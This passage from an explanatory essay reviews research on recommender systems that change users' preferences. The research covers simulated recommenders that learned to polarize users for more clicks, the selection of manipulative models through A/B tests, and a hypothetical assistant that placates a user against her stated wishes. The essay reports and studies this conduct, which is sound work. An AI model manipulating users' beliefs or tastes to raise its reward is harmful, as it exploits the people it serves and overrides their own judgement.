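In the model, a higher η increases engagement, but it also increases the average distance between the truth and what people read, and the gap between what the two sides read. In a simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the distance from 2.4 to 3.6 and the gap from 1.8 to 2.8. The proof assumes that an item's average rank improves linearly with its expected popularity, an approximation the researchers checked only by simulation. The result also depends heavily on who shares. If moderates are as likely to share as people with extreme views, a higher η instead brings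 readers closer to the truth and to each other.

Germano and colleagues looked for such an effect in real life using surveys from before and after January 2018, when Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy, the proportion of people with non-moderate political positions rose by 4.6 percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who didn't. In the United States, the proportion calling themselves very liberal or very conservative rose by 7.2 points more among Facebook users than among users of other social media. The standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 1.3 to 7.9 points for Italy and 0.6 to 13.9 for the United States.

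These are measurements of real people, but nobody assigned them to use Facebook. The comparison works only if the groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. The Italian survey didn't ask about Facebook specifically. Italy also held an election during the period, though leaving out the months before the vote didn't remove the effect. The paper reports that affective polarization in Italy rose by about 0.9 standard deviations, but the figures in its table imply only about 0.12.

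If the estimates are right, a change to everyone's feed may have had effects that Meta's 2020 experiments on small groups couldn't detect. But the surveys don't test the model's explanation, because they didn't record what people saw. Facebook's update also made feeds more personal, which by itself increases polarization in the model.

### Fitting the models to real users

Researchers can borrow a rule for how tastes change from psychology or the study of opinions, or try to learn one from data. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) cites work by Carroll and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues as examples of learning from data. Learning a rule this way is difficult partly because a changing taste and a fixed one can produce almost the same clicks. In the two-topic example, when the feed matches the previous round's click shares, topic A gets 88% of the clicks in the fifth round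 whether the person's taste follows the feed or stays at 0.6.

The share of posts people click on within each topic would eventually distinguish the two cases. By the tenth round, the person with the changing taste clicks on about 74% of the A posts, while the person with the fixed taste still clicks on 60%. But the rise could have another cause, such as the recommender getting better at choosing posts within each topic. Luo and colleagues faced this problem when users became more likely to watch the videos they were offered.

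The necessary records are often missing as well. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news recommender, had users' current lists of preferred topics but no dated record of how those lists had changed. The researchers could compare what people said they wanted with what they clicked on, but couldn't follow a preference over time. The recommender's logs also didn't cover everything people had seen.

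Some researchers use artificial users instead. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 language-model agents browsed a system that recommended only action and horror films. The agents came to rate these genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages, and generally rated very different genres lower. The researchers took this as a sign that their agents can reproduce the exposure effect. But language models learn from human writing, which includes descriptions of the effect, so the result isn't independent evidence that people respond this way.

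## When a recommender gains from changing its users

In most models of shifting tastes, the recommender changes people without gaining anything. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made a stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than show people what they already like to click on. In his account, people with extreme political views are more predictable, and the consequences of this process include a resurgence of fascism. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, zdgroff quoted the passage and asked whether anyone could support it.

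The passage makes three claims. The incentive claim is that a recommender would score higher on its own objective if it changed its users. The capability claim is that real recommenders can learn to do this. The historical claim is that they already have, and that this has harmed politics.

A recommender that maximizes clicks gains when a user has strong favourites that it can supply. Predictability alone is not enough, since someone who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable. Suppose a moderate clicks on half of political posts from either side, while a partisan clicks on 90% of posts from one side and 10% from the other. Both click on half of an even mix. But the recommender can get clicks on 90% of what it shows the partisan by showing only posts from their preferred side, while no feed will get more than 50% from the moderate.

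### A gain that comes one step later

Take a recommender that makes two recommendations to one person. It can start with item X, which leaves the person unchanged, or item Y, which makes them more likely to click next time:

| First recommendation | Chance of a click now | Chance of a click next time | Expected clicks in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Y | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Myopic optimization picks X because it maximizes only the immediate response. Long-horizon optimization maximizes the total over many interactions, so it picks Y, which yields a tenth of a click less now but three-tenths more later.

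Systems that plan in this way usually rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. A discount factor, γ, sets how much a later reward counts. Here X is worth 0.5 + 0.5γ and Y is worth 0.4 + 0.8γ, so Y is worth more whenever γ is above one third. At γ = 0 the system is fully myopic. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022) reports that the best γ in live tests depended on what the company counted, with 0.95 working best for watch time and 0 for interactions.

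Russell later co-wrote a narrower version of the incentive claim. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) says that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so that users are easier to satisfy. The passage in *Human Compatible* was about maximizing click-through in general, which would include a system that scores only the next click, and such a system picks X in the example.

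In real systems, the chance of the next click may rise without any change in taste. Y could be the first episode of a serial or, as zdgroff suggested, an introduction to a YouTube channel whose other videos the person will then want to see. A planner would still pick Y, because the totals are the same. If Y's immediate chance of a click were 0.55 instead of 0.4, a myopic system would pick it too. The person would change just as much, but the later gain would play no part in that system's choice.

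### Selection among myopic systems

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how a company can end up rewarding influence even if none of its systems plans ahead. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example when a news feed drives away the readers who are hardest to predict. There is an incentive to cause this shift if it would improve the algorithm's score. The incentive is hidden if the algorithm wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would.

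One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set γ, the weight given to future rewards, to 0, so the program should have defected, and with ordinary training it nearly always did.

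They then added an outer loop, population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. It regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth and makes small random changes to the copies' settings. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each still learned only from its current reward, but those that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them. More frequent comparisons made cooperation more common.

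Even without an outer loop, setting γ to 0 didn't guarantee myopic behaviour. In three of five runs with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, the program kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so it mostly cooperated in rounds when it was also benefiting from earlier cooperation. This made it overestimate the value of cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. When it showed a reader an article in the top position, readers of that type became more interested in the article's topic, and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The outer loop made predictions more accurate, but readers' interests also drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with the outer loop caused more drift than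 equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, those trained with it caused less drift, which suggests that only fairly good predictors could exploit the incentive.

The drift was an assumption of the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. Rotating the learners among separate groups of readers, so that none benefited from its own past influence, largely solved the problem in the simple games but not in the news simulation.

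Platforms also have an outer loop, because they choose between models by A/B test, giving different versions to random groups of users and keeping the one with better results. Suppose a company tests ten myopic recommenders on the two-step example. Nine pick X, but the tenth underestimates X's appeal and picks Y by mistake. Users of the tenth click 1.2 times on average, compared with 1.0 for users of the others, so the company adopts the tenth.

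The test works this way only if each group keeps the same recommender long enough for the later clicks to count. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest test that ran for two months with about 12 million users in each group. Tests at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, are often shorter. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a one-week test that judged a new recommender by time spent in the app and a seven-day measure of retention (whether users keep coming back). A one-week test can reward a recommender for influencing users only if the influence raises the test's measures within that week.

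Within that limit, the tests can detect very small effects. According to the same report, Kuaishou can treat a 0.01% improvement in seven-day retention as statistically significant. If a new model raised retention by 0.02% because it had slightly changed what people wanted, the company could detect the gain and adopt the model without learning why retention rose.

Real selection is also weaker than the simulated kind because a platform compares far fewer versions and retrains them constantly between tests, whereas population-based training repeatedly copies a learner's whole set of learned values. In the imaginary test, retraining on fresh clicks would soon correct the tenth recommender's estimate of X and undo its advantage. Selection should have a more lasting effect on things that retraining doesn't change, such as which responses a model predicts and how much weight each one gets. For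 example, if X's staff keep whichever weights do best in long tests, those weights could come to favour posts that change people.

### Tampering with simulated voters

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, formally defined the problem Russell worried about and tried to produce it in a simulation. They drew the recommendation problem as a causal diagram. One path runs from a recommendation to the user's recorded clicks and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs through the user's opinions to later clicks and then to the reward. They call user tampering "learnable" if the system can increase its reward through this second path.

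A system "exploits" tampering if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Suppose Y gets extra clicks by changing the person's taste. In a world without that effect, Y would bring 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 clicks and the planner would switch to X, so its real choice of Y counts as exploitation. The myopic system that picks Y because it gets more clicks now would pick Y in both worlds, so it isn't exploiting tampering, even though it changes the user.

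The simulation had five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each user 30 posts from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance each for centrist and right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing a post from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a limit of 0.75. They based this on a 2018 experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarization.

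The recommender was trained by Q-learning with a γ of 0.999. With left-wing users, it developed a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, though these got few clicks, and spent the second half showing left-wing posts to a user who was now keener on them. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist posts to centrists, whom the simulation made impossible to polarize. The strategy also worked on users who were not included in training.

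A recommender can get more clicks from a left-wing user by showing some right-wing posts first. Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the user's interest in left-wing posts by 1.2 (an invented figure). Thirty left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. Four right-wing posts would get only 0.4 clicks but raise the user's interest to the limit, and the remaining 26 left-wing posts would then get 19.5, for a total of 19.9.

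Yet a much cruder recommender earned about as much reward. It showed posts at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy even though others earned nearly as much reward. But the crude recommender also polarized users, by accident, and then gained reward from the change. Ten random posts include about three right-wing ones, which at the invented rate would raise a left-wing user's interest from 0.4 to 0.69.

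The simulation shows that an ordinary learning method can discover such a strategy when one exists. Whether one exists for real people depends on the assumption about backlash, which Levy's Facebook experiment gives some reason to doubt. A recommender trained on people who don't react that way would gain nothing by provoking them with the other side's posts. The simulated recommender also had only three sources to choose from and could train on as many simulated users as it needed.

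For the 2022 master's thesis *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr trained recommenders by deliberately rewarding them for manipulating simulated users' politics. Sparr cautions that the thesis doesn't prove that such tampering is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

### What companies have deployed

By 2018, Facebook was using reinforcement learning for some of its push notifications. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) explains that the older system added up weighted predictions of clicks and other responses, much as X's feed does. The new system estimated the total future reward from sending a notification, Q(send), and from not sending it, Q(drop), and sent it only if Q(send) was sufficiently higher. The reward counted people's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.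 The new system performed about as well as the old one at first, then better as engineers retrained it every day on data from people who had received its notifications.

A system like this can gain by building a habit of opening the app. This changes the user, though much less than shifting their politics would. The platform's checks show how closely planning and influence are connected. Before training, a tool looked for a feature of the situation that both depended on the system's actions and predicted its rewards. If there was none, the problem didn't call for reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes a similar point, that the method adds nothing over ordinary prediction if the problem has no sequential structure. In a recommender, many of those features describe the user. They may be as harmless as how recently someone received a notification,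 but a feature that tracked the person's tastes would pass the same check.

YouTube also had a reinforcement-learning system in production by 2018. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of many components that proposed videos for a separate model to rank. It counted rewards over only 4 to 10 hours, which is long enough to favour a video that starts an evening of viewing but too short to credit one that changes someone's politics over months.

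Long strategies are also hard to learn from past records, which come from earlier recommenders that made different choices. To correct for this, a new system can weight each record by how much more likely it is to make the recorded choice than the old recommender was. These ratios multiply over a sequence of choices. If the new system is twice as likely to make each of ten choices, the weight is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and a single session can outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues therefore dropped the ratios for later choices. As a result, their system valued a video partly by what older recommenders had tended to show after it, so it could not easily learn a plan that none of them had followed. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) extends the approach to whole sessions and corrects over several steps.

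*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports that the model that ranked YouTube's proposed videos was myopic, scoring them by immediate engagement. For a small share of users, the researchers replaced that score with an estimate of long-term engagement, leaving the network's structure and inputs the same. Over three weeks, those users had sessions with more engagement time. The result supports part of the capability claim, since the new system evidently learned something useful about what recommendations lead to. But the finding about the old model counts against the historical claim, because it means that in the year *Human Compatible* appeared, the established ranker on the platform most often accused of radicalizing people scored videos by their immediate appeal.

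Since then, companies have put more effort into long-run results. Kuaishou was working on this by 2023, when it published *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a Pinterest system that rewards a recommendation for the engagement that follows it. The table also covers *RecoMind* (2025), a test on 40 million users of a video platform, and two Kuaishou systems, from *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) and *SWIM* (2026):

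| Source | What the system optimizes | Result of the live test |
|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* | Engagement over a limited number of days | More engagement time per session than with the myopic ranker |
| *RecoMind* | Engagement over a session | 8.85% more watch events than with a one-step system |
| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | A user's long-term value to each creator | Watch time up 0.131%, weekly retention up 0.021% |
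| *SWIM* | The outcome of a whole session | Time in the app up 0.351%, seven-day retention up 0.048% |

The YouTube and *RecoMind* tests are the most informative about planning because they compared it with a myopic alternative. None of the results in the table shows how the systems achieved their gains, because minutes and return visits look the same whether a recommender keeps people longer by finding videos that suit them, by avoiding ones that annoy them into leaving, or by changing what they want.

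*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that likes, follows, comments and forwards rose by 9.6% to 29.2% with one Kuaishou system, while "cold-start" views, those of videos with little track record, fell by 44.7% on the main app. Some of the extra engagement may have come from showing users videos with more of a track record, rather than from changing them.

### A simpler explanation

Russell's mechanism is only one possible reason why a feed might fill with extreme posts and its users become more extreme. In the EA Forum discussion, reallyeli proposed a simpler one. People click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks shows it to them. They may become more radical and then click on more of it, but the algorithm would have shown them the same posts if their views had never changed. This is the case in which Y has a 0.55 chance of a click from the start.

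Later experiments fit the simpler explanation. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified angry posts, and Gauthier and colleagues found that switching on X's ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right. Scoring each post by its predicted responses, as X's code does, is enough to account for both results, even if the system gains nothing from changing its users.

Another commenter, SamClarke, thought it didn't matter whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally", since Russell's claim is that changing preferences is a good way to score well in training. In reply, reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether the best explanation for a model's success in training involves changed preferences. This is close to the test in Kasirzadeh and Evans' definition. It is also the right question for fixing the problem, because if extreme posts succeed by getting more immediate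 clicks, shortening the system's horizon won't remove them.

zdgroff accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would manipulate its users but doubted that today's could. Any gain from changing people would be lost in noise, the argument went, and would be small beside the gain from showing them what they already like. Suppose that ten showings of Y, at a cost of a tenth of a click each, permanently raise someone's chance of clicking from 0.50 to 0.51. The system gives up one click and needs 100 further recommendations to earn it back. A heavy user of a feed might see that many in a day, so even a tiny change in taste could be worth causing.

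Noticing the effect is harder, because one person's click rate over 100 recommendations varies by about 0.05 through chance alone, five times the size of the effect. Averaged over a million people, it would be easy to detect in an A/B test if some version of the recommender already happened to show Y more often. The objection is therefore stronger against a system that has to work out a long plan from old records than against a company that tries many versions and keeps the best.

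Other commenters thought Russell's mechanism likely. One, nora, argued that if preferences are malleable and algorithms are strong enough to detect this, there is strong pressure toward the behaviour Russell described, and that both conditions probably hold. Ozzie Gooen said that news channels seem to change their audiences, so an algorithm that sends people to those channels would change them too. zdgroff answered that this would take prolonged exposure, and that the media might be changing people's information, not their preferences. Flodorner thought Facebook's notification system was a reason for more concern, but noted that a myopic method might have done equally well. The YouTube and *RecoMind* comparisons now show that looking ahead can beat a myopic method, at least for video.

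Nobody appears to have published evidence of a live recommender that learned to shift users' tastes because doing so increased its reward. Most of the YouTube studies suggest that the site's recommender did not strongly push users toward extremes, at least in the years they cover. They don't rule out subtler changes, because a user can become more profitable without becoming more extreme, for instance by growing devoted to a single creator.

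Two experiments proposed in the discussion could be combined to test for this. reallyeli suggested letting an algorithm choose between content that people are likely to click on and content that gets fewer clicks but polarizes those who do click. zdgroff suggested giving a recommender to one group and not to another, then placing both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. A platform that already compares a planning recommender with a myopic one has most of what it needs for the combined test. It could find the items that the planner promotes even though people are less likely to click on them immediately, show them to a random group for several months, and then offer that group and a comparison group the same unfamiliar items. If the groups chose differently, and the difference made later clicks from the first group easier to get, the planner would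 have been benefiting from a change in what people wanted.

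## Estimating and limiting preference change

If a recommender changes what people want, an experiment on live users can reveal this only after the change has happened. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting the change before deployment and training the recommender to avoid it. They tested the idea on simulated users.

### From past choices to a penalty

The method represents a person's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, uₜ, and each item as a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists together gives the item's value to that person, and the researchers treat this value as engagement. X's Phoenix component matches posts to viewers with the same multiplication. At each step, the recommender offers a set of items, called a slate, and the person picks one.

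First, a neural network estimates each person's current preferences from records of past slates and choices. An assumed formula, called the choice model, converts that estimate into the probability that the person will pick each item in the next slate. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

The researchers then connect the network to a recommender that nobody has used yet. The network estimates a person's preferences, the new recommender offers a slate, and the choice model simulates a pick. That pick joins the person's history, and the cycle repeats. Running this for many simulated people forecasts how a population's preferences would change under the new recommender.

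Next comes a comparison with "safe shifts", changes that the researchers are willing to trust. They used two. In one, preferences stay at their starting point, u₀. In the other, which they call the natural shift, preferences move as they would if a recommender chose slates at random. The distance from a safe shift is:

distance = sum over time of the average of [value(item, uₜ) − value(item, safe preferences)]

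Here the item is whatever the person picked under the new recommender. If someone used to value prank videos at −1 and now values them at 3, each prank video they pick adds 4 to the distance. Changes in taste that never affect a pick don't add to the distance.

Finally, the training objective subtracts a penalty for each distance. After rescaling, the recommender maximizes the average, summed over time, of:

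value(item, uₜ) + ν₁ × value(item, u₀) + ν₂ × value(item, uₜ under random slates)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. With these penalties, the recommender scores an item by its value to the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would have become with random slates. The experiments gave these three values equal weight.

### The simulated test

The simulated users' preferences were directions on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. Users gradually adjusted their preferences to suit what they expected the recommender to offer. They also chose more consistently when their preferences were near 80 or, especially, 270 degrees, so a recommender could gain by moving their preferences toward those angles. The researchers built in this incentive to see whether the penalty would counteract it.

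Without a penalty, a long-horizon recommender drove users far from their starting point and gathered them in one region. A myopic one had a weaker effect of the same kind. The table shows the total value of the items users picked, judged by each version of their preferences (sums differ slightly because of rounding):

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random slates | Sum |
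|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender produced the most engaged users, but its recommendations would have been worthless to them by their original preferences. Adding the penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%, a loss the paper calls slight. A company might disagree, since even the plain myopic system produced more engagement than the penalized one.

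The high sum in the last row is weak evidence of success, because that recommender was trained to maximize that sum. The same row shows that its users would have valued their picks more with their old tastes than with their current ones.

Those figures come from training and scoring with the simulation's true rules. A platform would have only the learned network, so the researchers also trained and scored the recommenders with that. The penalized recommender still scored higher. But the network estimated the unpenalized recommender's sum at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalized one was much closer, at 15.15 against a true 15.52. The forecast was thus least accurate for the recommender for which a warning mattered most, perhaps because that recommender shifted users toward preferences that the past data hardly covered.

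### Preferences that nobody observes

The researchers could spot that error because they had written the users' preferences themselves. A platform has only the users' choices, and different preferences can produce the same choices. In the simulation, the chance of picking an item rises with β × value, where β measures how consistently a person follows their preferences. Suppose a person choosing between a cookery video and a prank video used to pick cookery 60% of the time and now picks it 69% of the time. Under this formula, the gap in value between the two videos may have doubled, or the gap may be unchanged and β may have doubled because the person now follows their preferences more consistently. Collecting more clicks on such pairs cannot show which explanation is right.

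Carroll and colleagues gave their network the correct choice model. When they substituted a flawed one, the network predicted choices less accurately, so a platform could catch some mistakes in its choice model by checking predictions. This check wouldn't catch a mistake like the one about β, because that mistake doesn't change any predictions.

People may also pick things they don't want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

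Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and counts only the reflective self's benefit. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item pulls the person straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. As long as the person chooses to visit at all:

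expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With invented values of v = 1.5 and W = 1, four feeds compare like this:

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0.83 | 0 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.50 | 6 | 1.5 |
| As hard to put down as the user will tolerate | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.5 | 0 |

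The second and third feeds produce equally long sessions, but one has made the user better off and the other worse off. A platform that judged feeds by session length couldn't tell which had happened, even if it wanted only to please its users. It would choose the fourth feed, and if it then raised p slightly more, its most engaged user would abruptly quit.

Users' preferences don't change in this model. But Carroll and colleagues' network infers preferences from choices, so it would count a user's urge to consume the next item as a preference for it. Penalizing a recommender for moving users away from their initial preferences could then preserve a habit they would like to lose.

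### Asking instead of watching

Surveys seem the obvious remedy. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. The participants then divided ten coins among eight similar posts based on what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them more.

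The analysis covers only 20 people, and the researchers excluded anyone without a gap between coins and behaviour. The recruitment figures suggest that 34 of 38 otherwise eligible people had such a gap. But the test was easy to meet, because people only had to engage with low-quality news and then give that category one coin or none. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins, so giving one coin is weak evidence that someone rejected low-quality news.

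*When Exposure Is Not Attention*, the audit of a news app, found that for 77% of 698 users, the topic they clicked on most was among the interests they had selected. Much of this agreement could be chance, because the figure was still 62% when the researchers shuffled the lists of interests among users. What people say they like and what they click on are related, but neither is a good substitute for the other.

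Stated preferences have another weakness as a measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. For example, they favour a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. A platform that surveyed users monthly to detect changes in taste might therefore cause some of the changes it found.

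### Compared with what?

Even with perfect measurements, we would still have to decide what to compare them with. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a very crude baseline. By that standard, a girl who joined a video app at thirteen to watch cartoons would count as harmed if she watched political debates at eighteen.

The natural shift is supposed to allow for ordinary change. The researchers wrote that it would ideally describe someone who could see everything on offer and had full control over how their preferences developed. No such person exists, so they used random slates to approximate a world without the recommender. But a random feed can also shift preferences, in a direction that depends on the catalogue. Under the earlier rule, taste moves a tenth of the way toward whatever the feed shows in each round. If someone starts with a taste for cookery of 0.6 on an app where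 a fifth of the videos are about cookery, ten rounds of random videos would bring their taste to about 0.34. Measured against that baseline, a recommender that left their taste at 0.6 would appear to have shifted it by 0.26.

A chronological feed at least resembles something people have used. But it preserves the results of past recommendations. In the X experiment, people who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative posts in their chronological feeds. Taking the app away isn't neutral either, because people turn to other apps, as some of Meta's participants did with TikTok.

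The influence that changes people's preferences can also make them approve of the change, so asking them later whether they are glad of it is not a reliable alternative. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly but content, partly because of the assistant's influence, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

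### Cutting the path through the user

A different approach doesn't penalize change but stops the recommender from profiting by it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call something delicate if it is hard to specify what it should be and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their causal diagram contains the same two routes to reward as the one Kasirzadeh and Evans drew:

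recommendation → what the person watches now → reward

recommendation → the person's taste → what they watch later → reward

A path-specific objective counts only the first. It scores a recommendation as if the person's taste had developed the way it would have under some default, such as a random feed:

score = reward(this recommendation, taste under the default)

Changing the user's taste no longer raises the score, so the recommender has no incentive to do it. In the two-step example from the previous section, it would choose X, because Y's advantage came entirely from changing the user.

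Recommendations can still change users' preferences. If a conspiracy video is what someone is most likely to watch tonight, the recommender will show it for that reason alone, and their taste may change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues call a system stable if such side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right spots but not when used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, since people already withstand influence from many directions, but they admit that stability is hard to prove.

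In the first experiment, an agent has to fetch an ice cream. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary agent pushes them into a river to get past. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long way round. If it sometimes acts at random, though, it may push the person in by accident, and then it takes the short path. Similarly, a recommender with such an objective would use a taste it had changed unintentionally.

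The second experiment used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. Path-specific scoring slowed the drift in readers' interests without noticeably reducing accuracy. Some drift remained because the simulation makes readers more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers treated interests as delicate but let the recommender try to build loyalty, which is a moral judgement about which effects on people a recommender may pursue.

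The default taste also raises the baseline problem again. Experiments alone can't establish the score beyond a single step, because nobody can show a person one feed while giving them the tastes they would have had after another. The calculation therefore needs a simulated user or further assumptions, which brings back the difficulty of validating a model of preferences.

### Which version of the person counts

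Carroll and colleagues (2024) set aside the problem of measurement by assuming full knowledge of how preferences change, and ask what an AI system should then maximize. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would make him want to. The first one scores −100 by his current standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. A system that adds up his reactions as they occur will change his preferences if it looks at least three steps ahead.

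The researchers also proved a general version for cases with two possible tastes, where a user who acquires the second cannot return to the first. If the second taste allows even a slightly higher average reward in the long run, a system with a long enough horizon will induce it. This makes the incentive claim from the previous section precise, but it does not show whether real recommenders can discover a plan that induces such a change.

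Another character, Derek, comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, and if he became one he would hate it. The table lists the eight objectives that the paper compares:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| The person at the end | Converting Bob pays even when the system looks only one step ahead |
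| The person at the start | Derek becomes a miserable poet, and a Bob who already believes in conspiracies can never leave them behind |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help people develop better tastes, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| The person at each moment, with any influence on their development forbidden | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
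| The person now, for the next response only | Clickbait wins, though it destroys trust later |
| One version, selected in advance as the right one | Somebody has to select it, and the system may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

The paper places path-specific objectives and the 2022 penalty closest to the fourth row. A recommender trained to maximize total clicks belongs in the first row.

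Each objective fails because a person's preferences at different times conflict, and the numbers don't determine which are right. If the example were about opera instead of conspiracy theories, the same −100 and +100 would describe a man who dreads his first opera and ends up with a season ticket. Most people would think that Bob had been lucky. Any formula that protects Bob from conspiracy theories will also keep him away from opera, unless someone adds a judgement about which influence is legitimate.

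Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and give a counterexample or a serious limitation for each, but they don't prove that every possible objective must fail. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.

### Changes that people welcome

The opera case is also an objection to trying to keep preferences fixed at all. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that some users like the way content changes them, and that no causal analysis can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. That distinction depends on users' meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes to like them, and so would welcome a recommender that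 changed this preference more than one that preserved it. Someone with a guilty pleasure likes something they wish they didn't, and would want the recommender to weaken that preference.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, goes further and argues that recommendations help people find out who they are. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. Her frustration might surface only when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in that job, and she might then embrace a wish to be a painter. The colleague influenced her new preference, but it is still her own. Brown thinks a feed can prompt the same kind of questioning. He doesn't defend current feeds, though. Clicks reveal little about what people want to want, and an unexplained recommendation may mislead someone about themselves, so he favours systems that users can control and that explain their recommendations.

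Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender able to predict a change in a user's taste could ask for consent before causing it, much as film ratings warn people about content that may affect them. They concede that a system might get that consent by first changing the user's meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Meta-preferences are supposedly more stable than ordinary ones, but how easily a feed could shift them is unknown.

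A platform could reduce that risk by asking people when they join which tastes they would like to acquire or lose, before the feed has influenced their answers, and judging later changes against those answers. But the platform might then hold people to wishes they have outgrown, as Alice's assistant would have done by refusing her the junk food.

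## Whether the influence comes from the objective or the channel

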